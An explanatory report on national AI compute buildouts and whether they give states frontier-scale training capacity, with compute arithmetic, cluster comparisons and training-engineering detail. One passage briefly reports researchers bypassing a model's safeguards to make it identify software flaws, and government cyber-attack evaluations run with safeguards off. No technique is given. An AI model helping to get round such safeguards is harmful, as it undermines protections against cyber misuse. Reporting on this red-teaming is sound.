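# Do national AI compute buildouts spread frontier-scale training capacity to many states?

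## What does frontier training require, and why do governments want their own compute?

National AI compute buildouts are government programmes to fund, own or reserve large groups of AI chips. Governments in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and Africa have started such programmes. Some people expect the new machines to let many more states train AI models close in ability to the best in the world, which almost no one outside a few American and Chinese companies does now. Others expect the machines mostly to run finished models and serve researchers. Much of the disagreement depends on how much hardware and time it takes to train a leading model.

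### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input. Training means adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good. The arithmetic is nearly all multiplication and addition, but there is so much of it that ordinary processors are far too slow. Accelerators are chips that do this arithmetic very fast, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often measure a mixed collection in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

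No single accelerator can hold a leading model. One example is A.X K1, a Korean-language model with 519 billion parameters from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, with backing from the South Korean government. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects maintained by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the model's technical details. At one byte each, the parameters fill 519 gigabytes. The consortium's Nvidia H200 chips held 140 gigabytes apiece, so the parameters alone would occupy four chips. Training needs several times more memory than that for intermediate results, and far more speed than a few chips can offer.

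Developers therefore link hundreds or thousands of accelerators into a cluster. The chips have to combine their results at every step of a training run that lasts weeks, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. A cluster is tightly coupled if its network is fast enough for its chips to train one model as if they were a single machine.

Training starts with pretraining, a usually long stage in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. The A.X K1 consortium, for example, trained its pretrained model on examples of good answers, merged several versions of it, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

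These activities need different kinds of clusters. Pretraining needs one large, tightly coupled block of chips for weeks or months. Inference consists of separate requests, each of which a small group of chips can handle, so a government can spread it over many modest machines with ordinary connections between them. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between, since much of its computing goes to generating attempts, which is itself inference.

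### Two ways to count training compute

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. If the hardware is known, the sum is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time in seconds

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum in FLOP per second, as stated by its maker. Training runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and because parts fail. When a developer doesn't report what share of peak speed it achieved, a common guess is about a third.

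The US government chose 10^26 FLOP as the threshold in a short-lived export rule of January 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a University of Surrey preprint. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a third of that speed, one chip performs nearly 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 35,000 H100s for that long. With a thousand, it would take nearly ten years.

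The second method starts from the model and ignores the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the model then takes about four more.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. A.X K1 has 192 of these experts plus one that processes every token, and it uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any given token. Its training corpus was about 10 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 519 billion parameters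 would give a result about 16 times too large.

A.X K1 also allows a check of one method against the other. CNAS records that the consortium pretrained the model for about 73 days on H200s, starting with 1,024 chips and ending with 1,536, in 8-bit arithmetic. At that precision an H200 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster's theoretical maximum over the period was between 1.3 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the token method is right, the run achieved only 10 to 16 percent of peak. Assuming a third of peak would have given an estimate two or three times higher. The consortium may have passed some of the text through the model more than once, part of the arithmetic probably ran at higher precision, and the 73 days may include interruptions. Estimates of training compute are generally accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to tell a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26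 but not to distinguish much smaller differences.

Analysts normally apply both formulas only to the final training run. This leaves out experiments, failed attempts and often post-training, so a developer needs more computing power over a year than the final run alone requires.

### What governments are building

CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it with material public investment and explicitly ties it to national strategic interests. By June 2026, CNAS had found 185 such projects, of which 59 percent were infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers, chip clusters and schemes that hand out computing time), 32 percent were models and 9 percent were datasets. Infrastructure is also growing fastest, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

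The projects vary widely in scale. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100 and H200. A partition that France added to its Adastra supercomputer has 112 AMD chips. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared servers and aims to serve 300 users across at least five institutions by the third year.

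Government investment is more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90 percent. Other national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that these figures mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often do not distinguish them. Budgets are also an imprecise guide to the number of chips. The Abu Dhabi cloud's $3.54 billion budget would come to almost $900,000 for each of 4,000 accelerators, many times what such a chip costs, so most of the money must be for something else.

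Governments that back models commonly take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and train it further on local data. Most are not trying to match the leaders. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a starting point, 14 used Meta's Llama family. CNAS also counts 21 projects that train models from scratch below the frontier, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

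### Why own it: the directive of June 2026

CNAS finds four overlapping motives for building national compute. Governments want to protect sensitive data and secure AI for defence, attract investment and jobs, have systems that handle their own languages and norms well, and depend less on the United States and China. The first three rarely require frontier training. A ministry can keep its records in the country by running a decent model on domestic chips, and a government worried about its language can adapt an open-weight model. The fourth motive points most directly towards training a model of one's own, and the risk of dependence became real in June 2026.

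On 9 June the American company Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describes the order as a private letter from the Commerce Department that made foreign access conditional on US permission. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable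 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws, led to the order. Anthropic argued that this did not justify the order, because weaker models, some of them public, could find the same flaws. That claim rests on the company's own testing, and the government published no detailed case to compare it with.

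The episode lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let a set of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access returned on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported the next day that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

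Politicians reacted quickly. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, concluded that Europe needs its own language models and open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged countries to "build out and diversify". Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe complained that "we" control neither the models nor the computing capacity, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*.

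A government could protect itself against another such order without building a frontier training cluster. The order cut off a service that ran on Anthropic's side. A government could train its own model, but it could also keep an open-weight model ready on domestic chips, which takes only inference capacity and far less money. A national cluster would also be exposed to US decisions. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and the United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. An order could stop the next delivery of chips, though it could not recall installed chips as easily as it can halt a service.

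### The two views

Advocates usually present the spread of frontier training capacity as an aim rather than a forecast, but the aim makes sense only if it is achievable. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and operate capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. If Kutyniok's plan worked, it would add one European bloc to the frontier, which is far short of many states each having their own capacity.

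Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, a precedent that gives the optimists some support. The United States could still cut others off from GPS in a crisis, so the Europeans, Russians and Chinese together spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own, called Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou respectively. States will pay for their own version of a system they can already use if they doubt they will always have access to it.

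Woodward and Rogoyski nonetheless think that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, though smaller states could control inference, deployment and data. CNAS also writes that only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital for competitive frontier models. In the same collection of European researchers' comments, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Europe will not be able to compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats.

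The satellite comparison is weakest on cost. Galileo's builders had a roughly fixed target, whereas the cost of leading-edge AI grows two to three and a half times every year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The two sides also disagree about how good a fallback open-weight models are. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 is an adequate substitute for many purposes, but a government that wants the best cyber defence may disagree. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warns against counting on companies to keep releasing open weights.

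### What would count as spreading the capacity

Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "frontier". Frontier-scale training capacity can be defined as the ability to finish, in about 100 days, a training run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run at that date. A near-frontier model is about as capable as the best model of a year earlier. A state could produce a near-frontier model without frontier-scale capacity, for instance by building on another developer's open weights, and it could also own that capacity without ever training a good model.

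Size is the easiest part of the test to apply. If the largest known run were 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents by the arithmetic above. These would have to be in one tightly coupled cluster, unless developers can make training work across distant sites. Five clusters of 7,000 chips in five cities would have the same total but could not complete the same training run by ordinary methods.

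A frontier training run also needs most of the machine for about three months. That is hard to arrange at a public facility with hundreds of users, and impossible if a foreign company has already rented the machine. Training also requires people and data. Developing A.X K1 involved a telecoms company, a games developer, two leading universities and a dedicated data firm, among others. SK Telecom bought the chips itself, so the state backed the run without owning the cluster.

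Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a budget that would pay for the world's largest run today would, in about two to three years, pay for only a tenth of the largest run. A data centre can easily take that long to go from a minister's announcement to operation.

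## How large are national clusters beside those of the leading labs?

Several public machines already have enough accelerators to repeat a leading training run of 2022 or 2023, but all are far smaller than the sites where American labs train and run their newest models. Germany's JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has 23,536 accelerators, while the largest AI data centres now have the computing power of about a million H100s.

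The table lists nine national systems and programmes. The first four are single machines already in operation. The last column gives the FLOP each could deliver in 100 days if one training run used every chip at a third of peak speed. A dash means there is no reliable power figure for the whole programme.

| System | Chips | Power (MW) | Status | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 17 | Running since 2025 | 7 × 10^25 |
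| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,000 GH200 | about 7 | Running since 2024 | 3 × 10^25 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | about 6,100 H200 | about 4 | Running since 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | about 5,400 GH200 | about 4 | Running since 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| India's public pool | about 38,000 of mixed types (late 2025) | – | In use, at several private providers | 1 × 10^26 in total |
| FRONTia, Japan | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | 140 | Planned for June 2028 | 5 × 10^26 |
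| One EU "gigafactory" | about 100,000 | – | Planned | 3 × 10^26 or more |
| South Korea's programme | 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | Announced | 2 × 10^27 in total |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | up to 600,000 Blackwell | – | Announced | 4 × 10^27 in total |

### How firm the counts are

Operators of public supercomputers usually publish their hardware specifications, so the figures for running machines are good. JUPITER has around 24,000 chips, according to *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer* from Helmholtz, the German research association. Von St. Vieth (2025) of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which runs the machine, described a design of about 6,000 nodes with four chips each in *JUPITER*. The exact count is in *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a tally of AI hardware by the investment firm Air Street Press.

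The chip count for Alps is an estimate from its benchmark score. IT-Online reports 434.9 petaflop/s for Alps, compared with 1,000 for JUPITER. Both machines use the GH200, so Alps should have somewhat over 10,000 of these chips. The power figures for Alps, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI are estimates that use JUPITER's draw of about 0.7 kilowatts per chip.

The lower rows show how much hardware a country may get, which is far more than one training run could use. India's chips are spread across the data centres of several private companies, and the government pays part of the hourly price. Korea's 260,000 chips are a national total. The government's own share is about 50,000, and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai account for much of the rest. The EU figure is a planning target from 2025.

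Announced chips also take a long time to arrive. In July 2026 Air Street Press counted about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell GPUs in operation worldwide, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced, including those for the Korean and Saudi programmes. Less than 5 percent of the total was in operation.

### JUPITER, step by step

JUPITER is best known for its TOP500 ranking, which is the wrong measure for comparing it with the leading labs' clusters. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed it fifth in the world in June with a score of 1.000 exaflop/s, or 10^18 operations per second, and reported no change to the top ten in November. The benchmark behind the ranking solves equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulation. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process many times faster. Most companies also don't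 enter their AI clusters, so a machine can rank fifth while dozens of commercial AI sites have more computing power.

The GH200 joins an ordinary processor to a GPU of the H100 generation, whose 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. All 23,536 together therefore peak at about 2.3 × 10^19, or 23 exaflop/s. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At a third of peak:

23,536 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP

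The least certain input is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. The Korean A.X K1 run seems to have achieved 10 to 16 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak, which is 20 to 32 percent of their 16-bit peak. At 20 percent of its 16-bit peak, JUPITER would deliver only 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Beside the leaders' training runs

Public estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Running at a third of peak speed, JUPITER could match that in a month and Isambard-AI in a little over four months. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are much higher, at 4.6 × 10^26 and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. JUPITER would need roughly two years to train either one at the same rate.

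Estimates for 2026 are scarce because the leading labs publish little about how they train. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, though data on closed models after early 2025 are limited. A copy of Epoch's model list on the web page *Power & grid demand* includes Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, at about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is slightly less than the list gives for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of 2023, so it is little help in estimating the size of the largest runs.

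Two rough estimates suggest that a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP is now feasible, though neither is evidence that anyone has done one. If the largest runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest in November 2026 would use 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2, the xAI site in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which at a third of peak performance would deliver about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

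Whether JUPITER has frontier-scale capacity depends on the share of its peak performance it sustains in training. The threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. JUPITER meets it at a third of peak but not at 20 percent. Alps, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI fall short at both rates. If a lab has completed an undisclosed run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, JUPITER falls short by a factor of more than four even at a third of peak.

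### FRONTia, the most serious attempt to build a national training machine

Unlike the others, Japan's next system is meant for developing models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It is part of FRONTia, a project of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Noetra will build the project's data centre and train the models. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded Noetra, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it.

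Noetra and the national research institute AIST won the government tender on 30 June 2026. The project has 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for its first year and up to a trillion yen (about $6.1 billion) over five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. Funding is secure for only the first two years and then depends on annual reviews. The racks alone would cost $1.9 to $2.7 billion at current quotes. OpenAI, by comparison, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

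On 16 July, NVIDIA (2026) announced 27,500 GPUs of its Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, for a 140-megawatt site. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, promises "massive scale for frontier AI training". *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, is a better guide, and puts the machine's theoretical 8-bit speed at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. ABCI 3.0 has 6,100 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so 30 times its speed is about 183,000 H100-equivalents.

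The estimate of 183,000 H100-equivalents is plausible for 140 megawatts of power. Colossus 2 has about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a rate that would give about 163,000, and Rubin chips should provide more computing power per megawatt than the older chips in Colossus 2.

That many chips would deliver about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at a third of peak performance. Japan could then repeat a run the size of Grok 4's about three years after xAI released the model. That would be a large advance on JUPITER. It might be enough to lead in robotics, where few developers have trained models that large, but it would be less impressive for a general-purpose model.

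IDC reports that construction will start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Noetra plans a reasoning model in fiscal 2026, a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one with spatial awareness by fiscal 2030. Japan's fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027, before construction begins, so Noetra will have to train its first model on other machines.

Noetra has experienced people. The leader of the Japanese model Sarashina runs the management side, and the head of Preferred Networks, which makes the Japanese model PLaMo, leads the joint research. IDC sees a greater risk in the data, because the investors have to share confidential factory and product records with competitors. Each investor may also want the model to suit its own business. The pretrained weights will be available to developers across Japan, so companies outside the consortium would benefit too.

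### The record keeps moving

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 probably has more computing power, though, because its chips do more computation per watt. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, draws only 42 megawatts, according to Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

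FRONTia would be about a seventh the size of New Carlisle if it opened today. The gap should be wider by the time FRONTia opens, but how much wider depends on the projection method.

| Largest AI site compared with FRONTia | By power | By computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 7 times | 6 times |
| Largest planned site, first half of 2028 | 16 times | 20 times |
| Past trend extended to June 2028 | 28 times | about 50 times |

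The trend figures use doubling times of ten months for the record in electrical power, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and seven months for the record in computing power, also from Epoch AI. Computing power grows faster because newer chips are more efficient. The computing trend is fitted to only ten observations from about five sites, some of which set the record more than once as they grew. When Epoch varied the data within their margins of error, the growth in computing power ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, with a central estimate of 3.3.

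The estimate from planned sites is lower. The largest by electrical power is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The largest by computing capacity in the June 2026 data was Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend. It thought growth faster than the trend was unlikely through 2028.

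The planned sites are probably a safer guide than an extrapolation, because construction shows up in permits and satellite images, whereas an extrapolation assumes money and electricity that nobody has yet secured. Delays could leave capacity in late 2028 below what the planned sites imply, but it could also be higher. Epoch includes a site only once construction has begun, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that starts in early 2027 could also be ready by late 2028.

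FRONTia's opening date is also uncertain. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give one, and the company refers to training very large models "as the AI factory expands", which suggests the site will open in stages. Fourteen months from groundbreaking to operation would be quick. Buildings at Huawei's AI campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If the power record doubled every ten months, a six-month delay would widen the gap by half.

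The 140-megawatt figure may also overstate FRONTia's size relative to Fairwater. Epoch's figures cover only computing hardware. If Nvidia's figure includes cooling and other overheads, FRONTia's hardware might get about 100 megawatts, and Fairwater would be 23 times as large.

When JUPITER joined the TOP500 list in June 2025, the largest AI site had about 13 times as much computing power. FRONTia will have nearly eight times JUPITER's computing power, but it would open further behind the largest AI site than JUPITER did, even if no sites are built beyond those already planned.

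Whether FRONTia counts as frontier-scale in 2028 depends on how the labs use their sites. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would pass the one-tenth test only if the largest known run were no more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Hyperion could deliver about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days if Meta used the whole site for one run. Labs seldom do this because they also need chips for experiments and serving customers, so FRONTia might narrowly pass.

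The Japanese government project would compare better with China's sites. Horinger, one of Huawei's largest campuses, has 170 megawatts of power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, when the Japanese project could have more at a single site.

### Who holds the world's compute

Shares by country are the least reliable of the available figures. According to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. These percentages are rough, because the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and companies disclose their clusters unevenly.

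The shift toward private ownership in the same data is probably more robust. Private companies' share of the listed computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7. Governments publish exact counts and companies often don't, so the missing machines are more likely to be private, and the true public share is probably even lower.

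Ownership figures are more complete because they are based on chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and it misses some owners. All five companies are American, but many of their data centres are abroad, so the 71 percent figure doesn't measure how much computing power is in the United States.

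The labs that train the leading models often own little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, partly from the same five companies, so shares by owner and by user overlap. Epoch AI gives these estimates of what each lab had at its disposal in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
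| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were in operation. The five labs therefore used between 38 and 51 percent of the working total. The intervals are wide for Google and Meta because outsiders can't see how those companies divide their chips among AI labs, advertising systems and cloud customers.

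The four running machines in the first table together have about 45,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.3 percent of the working total. OpenAI alone had nearly 40 times as much, though it used about half of that to serve its users. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so even a lab of that size uses only a small part of its chips for any one final training run.

The compute used to train models is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's list of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute at the frontier. The calculation leaves out models without a published estimate, which probably include some of the largest American ones.

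Epoch AI reports that its newer database of individual data centres covered 26 percent of world computing power in March 2026 and an estimated 44 percent by September, after expanding to 86 sites. The database also shows that a country's total computing power is a poor guide to its government's options. The Sines campus in Portugal, for example, should reach about 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, two and a half times FRONTia's expected size, but Epoch AI lists its user as Microsoft.

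## Are national clusters built to train one large model?

A cluster can train a large model only if its chips exchange results quickly and keep working together for weeks, which is hard to judge from the number of chips. JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI are each a single tightly coupled machine, and Swiss researchers have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on Alps. India's 38,000 chips are spread across several companies' data centres, and ordinary training methods could not use them all for one model.

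### One training step on 4,096 chips

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text and uses it to update every parameter. The best-documented case on a public machine is Apertus, an open multilingual model that ETH Zurich and EPFL trained on Alps with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes tests of the 70-billion-parameter version on up to 4,096 chips. Each step covered 16.8 million tokens. With 4,096 chips each processing about 723 tokens a second, a step took about 5.7 seconds.

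A model this size doesn't fit on one chip during training, so engineers first split each copy across a group of chips. The model consists of dozens of layers, which process the text one after another. Some chips share the arithmetic within a layer, while others take different layers. On Alps, the four chips in each server shared the work of a layer.

Training runs then split each batch of data among copies of the model. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali et al., 2026) uses a layout that spreads each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model across 32 chips. On 4,096 chips, that makes 128 copies, each reading about 131,000 of the batch's tokens.

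Each copy then has its own gradient, a list that gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter. The copies have to average their gradients before any of them adjusts its parameters, or they would become different models. No chip can start the next step until the average is ready, so the other 4,095 chips have to wait for the slowest one. One overheated chip or congested switch can delay the whole run.

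### Fast links and slow links

Chips in the same server, or in the same rack in the newest designs, exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Data going further travels through a network of cables and switches. On Alps and JUPITER, a chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other three chips in its server combined, but only 25 to the rest of the machine, according to Raffi and colleagues' figures. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips over NVLink, at up to 900 gigabytes a second in each direction per chip.

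The 18-fold difference in speed between NVLink and the network largely determines how engineers split a model. Four chips that share a layer exchange partial results several times per layer, which adds up to roughly 130 gigabytes sent per chip per step in the 32-chip layout. NVLink can move this in about 0.3 seconds, but the network would take more than five, nearly doubling the step time. Engineers therefore keep this traffic inside the fast group. A fast group of 72 chips gives them more ways to split a model, especially a mixture-of-experts model, in which chips that hold different experts constantly exchange data.

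Averaging the gradients has to use the network because the model copies are in different servers. Each chip in the 32-chip layout holds 4.4 gigabytes of gradients, and the usual averaging method sends about twice that. At 25 gigabytes a second, sending this takes 0.35 seconds, a small part of a 5.7-second step.

Training steps take longer on slower networks. The table below assumes Alps's chips and the Apertus step in every row and changes only the network. The share of peak is the 1.74 seconds that one step's arithmetic would take at peak speed, divided by the length of the step. The fastest network is from a cluster where the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its OLMo 2 models. The slowest is from TX-GAIN, a cluster at MIT Lincoln Laboratory where two H100s share one 25-gigabit Ethernet link (*Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025).

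| Network | Speed per chip (GB/s) | Averaging gradients (s) | Whole step (s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute cluster, US | 50 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 32% |
| Alps and JUPITER | 25 | 0.35 | 5.7 | 31% |
| Leonardo, Italy | 12.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 29% |
| TX-GAIN, US | 1.6 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 16% |

The last row is optimistic, because TX-GAIN's fast links only connect chips in pairs. If four chips shared a layer there, they would have to send those 130 gigabytes over the slow network as well. On the better networks, the loss may be smaller than the table shows, because software can do part of the averaging at the same time as the arithmetic.

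Adding chips also makes the problem worse if the batch stays the same size, because each chip has less arithmetic to do per step but the averaging takes about as long as before. Coles and colleagues measured about 80 percent efficiency at 4,096 chips, so those chips did as much work as roughly 3,300 would without such losses.

Raffi and colleagues found that communication took more time, generally 30 to 50 percent of the total, when they benchmarked layouts suited to very large models on European supercomputers. But their benchmark replaces the arithmetic with pauses, timed as if the chips ran at their theoretical top speed. Real chips are slower, so communication should take up a smaller share of a real run.

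### Failures and checkpoints

Large clusters fail often even when their parts are reliable. If each chip and its share of the surrounding hardware failed once in five years on average, a run on 4,096 chips would stop about every eleven hours, and a run on all of JUPITER about every two hours.

Software faults multiply in the same way. When the Swiss team moved to reinforcement learning, a program that picked connection numbers at random occasionally picked the same number twice on one server. Coles and colleagues put the chance of this happening at about 0.6 percent at small scale and 78 percent on 256 servers.

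To avoid starting over, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the model's successor, gives the size of a checkpoint for the 70-billion-parameter version as about 1.2 terabytes. Only 132 gigabytes of that is the model, and the rest is running statistics that the training method keeps for each parameter.

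Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. The Young–Daly formula gives the best compromise:

time between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × time lost per checkpoint × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and the run fails every seven hours, the formula gives an interval of 29 minutes between saves. The first Apertus run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at the speed above.

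The successor's three main pretraining stages at 70 billion parameters ran for 734 hours on 2,048 chips, split into 101 jobs. A job lasted about seven hours on average before a fault or the end of a reserved time slot stopped it. Start-up, checkpoints and stalls before failures made the average speed about 30 percent lower than the speed the chips sustained during normal training.

### The single machines: Alps, JUPITER and Isambard-AI

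Alps has the strongest training record of the three. Training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 chips at once. For its successor, Xu and colleagues kept about 90 percent efficiency when they doubled the chips from 1,024 to 2,048.

The successor achieved 20 to 33 percent of peak during normal running, or 14 to 23 percent overall after the 30 percent loss to interruptions. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, because CSCS caps each chip's power below what it needs to reach its nominal peak.

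Private labs can use more chips at once. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, about two and a half times as many as the largest Apertus job used. But the training was asynchronous, so the chips that generated attempts didn't have to wait for those that updated the model. Chips have to coordinate much more closely in pretraining.

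At the Swiss run's overall rate per chip, all of JUPITER would deliver between 3 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, short of the frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25. Even this estimate assumes that 23,536 chips would work together as efficiently as 2,048 did.

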